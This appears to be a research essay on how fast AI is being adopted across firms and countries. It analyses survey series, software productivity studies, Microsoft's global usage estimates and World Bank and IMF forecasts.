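In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities but much worse work on tasks outside them. Adaptation takes time partly because firms have to learn where they can trust AI, and learn this again with each new model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, countries gained power more by spreading a technology through their economies than by inventing it first.

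Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that AI needs far less new equipment than electricity did, because developers can deliver it through networks and devices that customers already have. They add that competition forces firms to adopt AI or lose business to those that do, and that governments fear falling behind rivals. Their boldest claim is that capable AI agents could do the integration themselves by studying how an organisation works, connecting its old software to the new, and learning on the job as a new employee does.

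In the logistic curve, this means that *k* rises as AI improves. Suppose adoption follows the 30-year curve until 2040, when it stands at 26%, and better agents then triple *k* to the 10-year rate. Adoption would reach 90% in 2047 instead of 2062. Uptake could therefore be slow in the 2030s and very fast soon afterwards.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the dispute hard to settle in advance. For example, researchers found almost no effect of language models on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. Sceptics can take this as a sign of slow integration, while their opponents can reply that electricity also had little measurable effect at first and that today's systems can't yet deploy themselves.

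A weakness of the claim about self-deploying agents is that, however capable an agent becomes, it can reorganise a company's accounts only after managers give it access to the records and authority to change them. Until then, even its persuasive plans need approval from people with budgets, legal duties and jobs to protect. Competition pushes software companies to take the risk of giving agents this control much more than it pushes courts or tax offices, whose users can't go elsewhere.

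### What carries over to software, and what to machines

The strongest reason for delay in David and Wright's account is the cost of abandoning a plant that still works, and this applies only weakly to software agents. If the factory owner in the earlier example could switch for $5,000 a year instead of $40,000, the new system would cost $75,000 a year and the old one $100,000, so waiting would make no sense. Firms do have old databases and contracts that are expensive to replace, but they can usually run an agent alongside them.

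The need for redesign carries over much better. An insurer might take 20 days to settle a claim that its staff work on for only three hours. The rest of the time is spent waiting for documents, a surveyor's visit and a weekly approval meeting. If AI did the three hours of work in a minute, the customer would still wait about 20 days. The insurer would have done what the Taftville mill did when it attached a motor to the old shafts. To gain more, it would have to let the system approve small claims immediately, which means changing who is responsible for errors.

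Rewriting such rules takes less time than rebuilding a factory, and AI could help draft and test them. Software agents therefore seem more likely to take about ten years than thirty to spread through competitive industries where mistakes are cheap to correct. A longer delay is more plausible in medicine, law and public administration. These estimates are judgements based on the mechanisms of adoption, because no earlier technology could help install itself.

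Robots are much more like motors. Someone has to build, deliver, power and maintain each one, and often adapt a building to it. If equipment lasts 20 years and owners replace it only when it wears out, they replace 5% of it each year. Even if every owner chose the new kind from the start, replacing half would take 10 years and replacing 90% would take 18. For infrastructure that lasts 40 years, it would take 20 and 36 years.

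Owners would scrap equipment earlier if robots saved enough money, but manufacturing capacity would then limit how fast robots spread. Suppose factories make one million capable robots in the first year and double their output every year. After nine years, they will have made about 500 million. If output doubles every two years instead, reaching that total takes more than 15 years. AI could speed this up by designing better robots and factories, though new mines, power lines and buildings would still take time.

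Rising wages sped up electrification in the United States, and low wages would further slow the spread of robots in poorer countries. Software agents also compete with cheap labour there, but they cost much less than robots. They could become worthwhile long before robots do, provided that people have the electricity, internet connections and digital records the agents need.

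## Measured use of AI in rich countries

In rich countries, most people can open a capable AI system in a web browser, so lack of access explains little of the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Mertens and colleagues estimated that by autumn 2025 the best models could do about 70% of 90-minute text tasks well enough for a manager to accept. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily.

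"Use" of AI can mean any of several steps, which can be years apart: trial, regular use, use in production, redesigned work and measurable output. A lawyer might try a chatbot once, and later use it every week to draft letters. Her firm might then rely on it to produce contracts for clients, and later redesign the work so that AI drafts every contract and lawyers only check them. The firm has measurable output from AI only when it completes more contracts or earns more per lawyer.

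Surveys that measure more than one step in AI adoption show large drops from one step to the next. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* covers American small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small firms. EntNerd's *OECD Study* describes an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms.

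| Respondents | Broadest measure | Narrowest measure |
|---|---|---|
| American workers (Allen) | 41% use generative AI for work | 12% use it daily |
| American small businesses (PYMNTS) | 88% have tried AI | 44% use it frequently |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni (The Tribune) | 86% use AI | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations |
| Small and medium-sized firms in OECD countries (EntNerd) | 61% use at least one AI application | About 15% go beyond simple tools for isolated tasks |

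The last two surveys did not use representative samples, so the drop within each row is more informative than the levels.

### The American series and its change of question

The US Census Bureau has the best regular data on AI use by American firms. Every two weeks since September 2023, it has asked businesses from a sample of about 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, or 10% of the sample, responded between November 2025 and February 2026, when the bureau added more detailed questions.

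Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). But Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that interviews found some people who had answered no were using AI for hiring or accounting. The bureau now asks about AI used in any business function.

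With the new question, the share was about 18% at the end of 2025. Most of the jump came from the change in wording. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, presumably because manufacturers were using AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

By July 2026 the share of firms using AI had risen to about 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). This was close to what firms had predicted around the turn of the year, when 22% expected to be using AI within six months. The rise weakens the argument of Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, which took a small fall in the old series as a sign that business adoption was flattening.

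These percentages give a two-person shop the same weight as a large bank. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure for the turn of the year from 18% to 32%. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta gave an employment-weighted figure of 78%. Allen attributes most of the gap between 18% and 78% to differences in whom the surveys sample and whether they count firms or workers. But weighting the Census data closes only 14 points of that 60-point gap. Differences in wording, who answers and who agrees to take part probably matter more than he suggests.

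Firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them use it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% use it only to assist people with tasks.

### When will half of American firms use AI?

The share of American firms using AI rose by four percentage points in the eight months to July 2026, or half a point a month. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 28 points to 50% in 56 months, by March 2031. The table shows how this date changes with the shape of the adoption curve and the choice of data.

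| Data | Path | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| New question, November 2025 to July 2026 | Straight line | March 2031 |
| New question | Logistic curve, all firms eventually adopt | Late 2029 |
| New question | Logistic curve, 60% of firms eventually adopt | Spring 2031 |
| Old question, year to September 2025 | Straight line | Early 2036 |
| Old question | Logistic curve, all firms eventually adopt | Autumn 2029 |
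| Old question in August 2025, new question in July 2026 | Straight line | August 2028 |

If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve reaches 50% sooner than a straight line because it is steepest at its midpoint. If adoption levels off at 60%, growth slows before the curve reaches 50%, and it gets there at about the same date as the straight line. If adoption levels off at 40%, it never reaches 50%.

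The last row is wrong because it treats the change in the question's wording as growth, an easy mistake to make when a chart joins the two series. This brings the date forward by two and a half years. Using only the old question makes the straight-line date about five years later, mainly because far fewer firms use AI in production than use it anywhere in the business. The two logistic curves that assume full adoption give nearly the same date, partly by luck, because the old series started lower but was growing proportionally faster.

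Because the period is so short, rounding alone could shift the projected date by more than two years. The straight line would reach 50% in March 2030 if the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, but in November 2032 if they were 18.5% and 21.5%. All these dates also use a weak definition of use, which counts a firm if it used AI for one business function in the previous two weeks.

### Large firms, small firms and individuals

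The OECD, most of whose members are rich, reports that the share of firms using AI in countries with data rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). The share has passed 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Firms across the OECD can buy much the same models, so the Nordic lead suggests that local conditions affect adoption considerably.

The OECD's *Digital Economy and Society Outlook* of November 2026, as reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with 250 or more. The 20% figure is similar to the American total only by coincidence, because the Census Bureau also counts firms with fewer than ten employees and words its question differently.

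The OECD projects that the gap in AI use between large and average firms will persist to 2030 unless governments give targeted support. By then, use among large firms could be nearly 80% higher than the average, down from 160% higher in 2025. The gap in percentage points could still grow. If 85% of large firms used AI in 2030, the average would be about 47%, a difference of 38 points compared with 32 in 2025. Even if every large firm used AI, the average would be only about 56% if large firms' use were 80% higher.

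Small firms' use of AI rose from 7% to 17.5% between 2023 and 2025, while large firms' use rose from 30.4% to 52.1%, according to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*. If small firms keep adding about five percentage points a year, they will reach the large firms' 2023 level in 2027 or 2028, more than four years after large firms in the same economies.

In 2025, 37% of individuals used generative AI. The figure was 68% for people aged 16 to 24 and 14% for those aged 55 to 74, although 87% of the older group used the internet.

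### From adoption to profit

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. That is about four times the Census share, so the respondents don't represent ordinary firms.

Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" means the organisation has moved beyond experiments and pilots, but the figures don't measure how much of the work agents do.

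The share of respondents who credited AI with any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes was 37%, the same as in 2025. Only about 6% credited it with at least 5% of those earnings and called its value significant, also unchanged. Companies that already benefited could have gained more without changing the first figure, but a large increase is less likely because the second figure did not rise either. Both figures depend on what respondents believe, and few companies can calculate what they would have earned without AI.

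Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% of companies said they had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the history of electric motors, but it is weak evidence that redesigning workflows caused the success, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

Respondents have also expected job losses too soon. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

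*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, found even smaller effects in a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected 1.4% over the next three years. Klement notes in *High hopes* that adoption rose from 61% to 71% of British firms in less than a year.

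### More code, but not as much more software

Programming is a useful test of the later steps because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured this in merged pull requests, which are code changes that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

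The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after it. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use.

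The company did not choose at random who would use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company also had unusually good conditions, including no limit on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. A bank with decades-old software might therefore gain much less.

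Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers undid more changes, but that number grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although the measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

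In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers through to finished software. The developers used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and each was matched with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

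| Output | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the production equation from the models of AI takeoff. In a simplified case with two equally weighted inputs, code and human review, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

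The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces grew after mid-2025, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which.

Like He and colleagues, Demirer and colleagues used observational data, although they matched developers on earlier activity and ran several checks. Their data also largely miss software that companies write for their own use. That omission could be important, since 32% of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

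### Causes of delay

More capable AI could ease the shortage of reviewers if companies trusted it to check its own work. At the software company in the first study, automated review overtook human review within months. Hospitals and courts, where mistakes are harder to reverse, would probably adopt it more slowly.

How far a firm integrates AI depends heavily on the skills and technology it already has. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found in data from 15 OECD countries that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones, and that education, computing skills and earlier digitalisation are critical to adoption. According to *Who Adopts AI?*, the make-up of a firm's workforce mainly predicts whether it adopts AI at all, while its size and digital maturity also predict how widely it uses AI. Hiring skilled people may therefore help a firm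 start using AI, but not use it much more widely if its records and systems are poor.

Skills are still a common obstacle. In a survey of American small-business workers reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 41% mentioned a skills gap, and only about one in ten had been offered formal training. In the same survey, 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business. The OECD similarly found that 43% of older people saw no need for AI, while only 12% cited a lack of skills, and training alone wouldn't persuade people who see no use for AI.

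The evidence on liability is weaker. According to WAM, firms told the OECD that they were uncertain about legal and data-protection requirements. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that six in ten small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI. None of the surveys measures how much adoption these concerns prevent.

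A fifth of the organisations in the McKinsey survey had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. At the software company, monthly spending per developer on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

### How long is the deployment lag?

Half of American firms would be using AI about seven years after ChatGPT's November 2022 launch if adoption follows the faster logistic curve, or about eight years after if it follows the straight line. Neither figure measures how long a particular capability takes to reach firms, because a firm that first adopts AI in 2029 will probably start with a recent model and may be using abilities that are only months old.

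The software company gives a better measure of the lag for a single kind of tool. With willing management and a generous budget, it took ten months to double its output of pull requests. But three stronger models came out during that time, and He and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from that of practice. Developers may have needed many months to learn to use AI well, or some of the apparent deployment lag may have been a wait for more capable models, as Patel argued about slow uptake in general.

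The data therefore support an adoption lag of around a year for well-funded software companies, and several more years before even light use reaches half of all firms. They don't yet show when work will be redesigned around AI across an economy. More large companies are using agents, but the share of organisations reporting higher profits from AI has not changed.

Low adoption today is also weak evidence about more capable systems, because most current tools leave the checking to people. In the simplified example with code and review, if AI supplies ten times as much code as before, output rises by only 26%. If AI also doubled the capacity for reliable review, output would rise to 2.5 times its original level. A firm that saw little benefit for years could see a large one soon after AI took over the step that limits its output, and other firms would have a much stronger reason to adopt it.

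Better AI would also help with the lack of perceived need and the lack of skills, but it would do less about legal obstacles. Customers still wouldn't have more time to use new apps, so part of the gap between code written and software used could remain even if AI did all the programming.

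## Measured use of AI across richer and poorer countries

Few poorer countries have regular surveys of AI use by firms, so comparisons between countries mostly count individual users. Microsoft publishes the broadest series. For each of 147 economies, it estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, and it groups the economies into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The table's 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its early 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* is the source for the newest figures, which Microsoft released in September.

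| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South widened by 2.8 percentage points over the whole period, but the ratio between their shares stayed close to 1.8. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups, which added more points to the North's larger share. Microsoft emphasises the widening gap. The stable ratio makes the divide look less dramatic, but the South is not catching up on either measure.

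The world averages imply that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the North. About two thirds of the world's AI users are therefore in the South, even though people there are much less likely to use AI.

### How long would catching up take?

If each figure represents the middle of its period, the South gained 2.3 points in the ten and a half months to the first quarter of 2026, or 2.6 points a year. At that pace, it would need 4.6 years to gain the 12.1 points that separated it from the North. With the second-quarter figures, the pace is 2.8 points a year and the difference is 12.6 points, so the South would still need 4.6 years. It would reach the North's mid-2026 level around the end of 2030.

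The North has been gaining 5.2 percentage points a year and would be at about 53% by then. If both groups keep adding users at a constant rate, the country lag grows at higher levels of use, but it grows much less if both follow logistic curves towards full adoption.

| Share of people using AI | South reaches it on a straight line | Lag behind the North | South reaches it on a logistic curve | Lag behind the North |
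|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.8% | End of 2030 | 4.6 years | Autumn 2029 | 3.3 years |
| 40% | Early 2035 | 6.5 years | End of 2031 | 3.8 years |
| 50% | Summer 2038 | 8.2 years | Autumn 2033 | 4.1 years |

Little more than a year of data can't show which path is right. Full adoption is an optimistic assumption for a group of countries where only 66% of people have internet access. But use can rise abruptly, as it did in South Korea, from 25.9% to 40.6% over the same period. Microsoft attributes that rise to government policy, better Korean in OpenAI's models and a craze for AI-generated pictures. South Korea is rich and well connected, so few countries in the Global South could easily repeat this.

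All these lags concern only whether people use AI, not later steps such as redesigned work or higher output. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* points out that Microsoft counts a person who visited an AI service once the same as one who uses it every day. In 2030 the South might reach the level of use the North had in mid-2026, when McKinsey's survey still showed no rise in the share of organisations that attributed any earnings to AI.

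People in the North and South also use AI for different purposes. According to Blu Radio, Microsoft found that in the South, homework questions make up a 32% larger share of requests to its Copilot assistant than they do worldwide, and self-directed learning a 29% larger share. Northern users more often ask for advice or compare products before buying. Help with schoolwork may be valuable, but it would take years to affect economic output.

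### How Microsoft counts a user

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes the estimates. It starts with Windows computers and tablets whose users share diagnostic data, and counts how many of these users visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It then scales the result up to the whole working-age population:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

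Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. This threshold seems to apply to all use of the Microsoft product, not just use of AI, so a person who visited an AI service once would still count.

The scaling is least reliable in poorer countries, where computers are scarce. The formula treats the country with the fewest computers per person as if a tenth of its people had one. Misra and colleagues added this floor because the estimates would otherwise be unrealistically low. But if only 2% of people in a country have a computer, the floor makes the estimate five times as high. The phone adjustment assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use. In effect, it applies the habits of computer owners, who are probably better off, to people who have only a phone.

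Microsoft also has to avoid counting the same person twice, so it assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. If 10% of people use AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, this assumption implies that 1.5% do both and the total is 23.5%. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be only 15%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, but expect the overestimate to be slight.

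Microsoft gives countries with too little data a regional average, so Burundi, Ethiopia, Uganda and five of their neighbours all have a figure of 6.4%. Where unusually few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's own result with the global average. If the sharing rate is half the average, the two count equally. Both procedures can make countries look more alike than they are.

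A change in the length of the measurement period may also have hidden some growth. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) describes the figure for late 2025 as the share of people who used AI during the half-year, whereas the 2026 figures cover quarters. Fewer people will use a product at least once in three months than in six.

China is the largest uncertainty because it has between a fifth and a quarter of the South's working-age people. Misra and colleagues reported that Chinese use rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free model in January 2025. Yet Microsoft's figure for early 2026 was only 16.4%, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, which adds that Microsoft lacks consolidated data for China. It seems unlikely that Chinese use fell,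 and Forsal.pl notes that China's official statistics had put use much higher.

Microsoft plans to include more AI services in its next report, which should raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. If China's figure rose by ten points, the South's average would rise by 2 to 2.5 points and the gap would shrink by the same amount, even if nobody new had started using AI. As with the US Census series, joining the old and new figures into one series would be misleading.

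AI use also varies widely within each group. Forsal.pl calls the labels misleading because the North includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two countries with the highest use. Both are too small to change the Northern average much. But Costa Rica, in the South, had a usage rate of 29.7% in the second quarter of 2026, above that average. Colombia, also in the South, had a higher rate than Japan, at 25.9% compared with 24.7%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Income may be a better dividing line. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000.

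### ChatGPT use among internet users

World Bank figures for April 2025 show a far wider gap than Microsoft's series. Nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The high-income share was more than five times the lower-middle-income share and about 35 times the low-income share. In Microsoft's series, the North's share was 1.75 times the South's at around the same time.

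Counting only internet users narrows the gap in Microsoft's data, because people in poorer countries are more likely to be offline. Dividing the share of people using AI in the first quarter of 2026 by the share with internet access gives about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South. Misra and colleagues found that an average of 23% of connected people used AI in the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data, compared with 20% in the other countries.

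The two sources therefore differ on how much expanding internet access would help poorer countries catch up. Misra and colleagues conclude that internet access is the main barrier and that there is plenty of demand among people already online. On the World Bank's figures, most internet users in poor countries do not use ChatGPT, so connecting more people would by itself help much less than Misra and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

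Some of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. The World Bank figures cover only ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft includes DeepSeek, which it estimates is used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions. An earlier World Bank study relied on website visits, which can miss people who use only an app. But these differences seem too small to explain the whole disagreement. Microsoft's estimate for India in the first half of 2025 was 20% of internet users, more than four times the World Bank's average for India's income group. The sources are much closer for rich countries. Microsoft's estimates were 28% of internet users in Germany and 19% in Japan.

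Some of Microsoft's figures for the poorest countries are also implausible. They imply that 55% of internet users in Burundi and 51% in Chad used AI in early 2025, compared with 46% in Norway. The regional averages and the floor for computer ownership are probably the cause. Misra and colleagues support their estimates with Google search data showing high relative interest in ChatGPT in countries such as Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, but search data is weaker evidence of use than usage data.

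Microsoft therefore probably overestimates use in the poorest countries, while the World Bank figures underestimate total AI use because they leave out ChatGPT's competitors. The series for the South doesn't show how far behind low-income countries are, because middle-income countries such as China and India make up so much of the South's population. The lag of four to five years is better treated as an estimate for those larger economies, and it could be much longer for Burundi or Chad.

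### Faster growth and a wider gap

The evidence that poorer countries are catching up is mixed. OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT use is growing faster in lower-income countries than in higher-income ones. Microsoft lists Mongolia, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between June 2025 and early 2026, with increases of 25% to 32%. But in Microsoft's January report, the ten economies with the largest increases were all high-income.

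The lists differ because the January ranking uses percentage points and the later one uses growth relative to the starting level. AI use in Laos grew by 31%, from 6.0% to about 7.8% of working-age people, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. In Ireland it grew by 16%, from 41.7% to 48.4%, a gain of 6.7 points. The ratio of Ireland's rate to Laos's fell from 7.0 to 6.2, while the gap between them widened from 36 to 41 points.

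OpenAI's finding is compatible with a widening gap for the same reason. If the share of people using ChatGPT rises from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, use quadruples in the poor country and grows by half in the rich one, but the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 26. OpenAI also measures only its own product and groups countries by income, so its growth rates may differ from those for Microsoft's much broader South.

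The North and South showed a weak version of this pattern in the second quarter of 2026. The South's share grew by 5.2% and the North's by 4.7%, but the gap widened by half a percentage point. At those growth rates, the South would need more than 30 years to catch up, and both shares would pass 100% long before then, which is impossible. The gap is more likely to close because the North runs out of people who haven't tried AI.

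### Conversations with Claude

Counting users leaves out how much each of them uses AI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, counted conversations instead. They took a random sample of one million from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's assistant Claude between 4 and 11 August 2025, and located each by its internet address. For every country they calculated

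usage index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ its share of the working-age population

A country with an index of 1 has the same share of Claude conversations as of working-age people. The United States had 21.6% of conversations and an index of 3.62, which implies that it has about 6% of the working-age people in the countries covered. India had 7.2% of conversations and about 27% of the working-age people, for an index of 0.27. The United States therefore had about 13 times as many conversations per working-age person as India.

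The index was highest in Israel, at 7, and Singapore, at 4.57, compared with 0.36 in Indonesia and 0.2 in Nigeria. Across countries, each additional 1% of GDP per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more use of Claude per person, so a country ten times as rich as another would typically have about five times the use. Income isn't the only influence, since France and Germany both had an index below 2, about half that of South Korea. The data cover a single week, so they can't show whether poorer countries are catching up.

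Microsoft's estimates show a much smaller gap, with 26.3% of working-age Americans and 14.2% of working-age Indians using AI in the first half of 2025, a ratio of less than two. If Claude were typical of all AI products, the average American user would have about seven times as many conversations as the average Indian user. Claude is probably not typical, because it may be more popular in the United States, and some conversations involve far more work than others. But differences in how much each user uses AI could well be large, as Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, and they would not show up in a count of users.

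Richer countries use Claude for a wider variety of work. More than half of Indian use involved coding, compared with about a third worldwide. As use per person rises, a larger share goes to education, science and office work, although the pattern is noisy. Some national differences probably reflect local industries. India has a large software sector. Brazilians used Claude unusually often for legal work, and Brazil's courts adopted AI early.

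Appel and colleagues also distinguished automation, in which a person hands Claude a task to complete, from augmentation, in which the person works through it with Claude or uses it to learn. They found more automation in countries with low use per person, even after adjusting for differences in the tasks. They suggest that this may be because of culture or economic conditions, or because early adopters everywhere prefer to delegate.

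If early adopters explain the pattern, automation may become less common among users in poorer countries as more people start using Claude. The pattern isn't evidence that these economies are automating faster, because it only covers how a small number of people use one product. An Indian programmer who delegates every task to Claude raises the measured rate of automation, but a nearby office that has never used AI doesn't affect it.

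## Forecasts for poorer countries and the world

If user numbers follow recent trends, the Global South will reach the North's mid-2026 level of AI use in 2029 or 2030. But people can use a chatbot without working much differently, and few forecasters have tried to estimate when AI will change how people in poorer countries earn a living. International organisations have estimated how much AI could add to output over a period of years, but their headline figures don't include a year in which poorer countries will use AI as much as rich ones do.

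### A century's progress in a decade

AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), because it can ease their shortage of experts. Many poorer countries have too few doctors, agricultural advisers and skilled officials, and training enough of them can take generations. AI can do some of this work itself or help less qualified people do it. For example, a nurse with an AI screening tool might detect an eye disease that once required a specialist to find, and patients would benefit years before the country had trained more specialists.

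In its announcement of the report, the World Bank (2026) said this depends on governments moving quickly to close gaps in electricity, internet connections, skills and the quality of institutions. Meeting these conditions could take more than a decade. If a country needs 20 years to provide reliable electricity and schooling, and AI then delivers a century's progress in ten, the whole process takes 30 years. That would still be remarkable, but a reader who overlooked the conditions would expect it by 2036. The claim is also hard to check, because it has no starting year or probability and there is no agreed measure of a century's progress.

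The best evidence that AI can help poorer countries comes from trials of particular tools. Pupils in Ghana who used an AI mathematics tutor by text message for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a full year of learning in eight months, for about $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI imaging helped clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. But the World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving services on a large scale is hard to find. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

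### Which jobs are exposed

The World Bank also estimates how many existing jobs generative AI could automate or make considerably more productive:

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 79.3% | 67.1% |

In poorer countries, AI could assist workers in 3.6 jobs for every job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. The World Bank therefore sees more promise in using AI to help workers in poorer countries than in using it to replace them.

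Researchers produce these figures by dividing each occupation into tasks and rating how well generative AI could do them, whether or not the employer has a computer. The figures are not forecasts of job losses, and they are based on today's tasks and today's AI. If robots learned to plant rice and lay bricks, exposure would rise most in the countries where it is now lowest. High-level machine intelligence, which by definition can do every task, would bring exposure close to 100% everywhere. The 4.5% is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the systems that most capability forecasts describe.

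A small share of jobs can also account for a much larger share of growth. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and computing accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

### How much growth, and for whom

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), modelled the effect on each region of the world. They started with the productivity boost that AI might give a benchmark economy and scaled it:

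regional boost = benchmark boost × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure here is the share of workers in occupations that AI could strongly affect. It is up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 if a region can freely obtain the technology it needs.

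The formula multiplies exposure, preparedness and access, so disadvantages compound. A country with half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness gets a quarter of the boost. If export controls on chips also halve the country's access, it gets an eighth.

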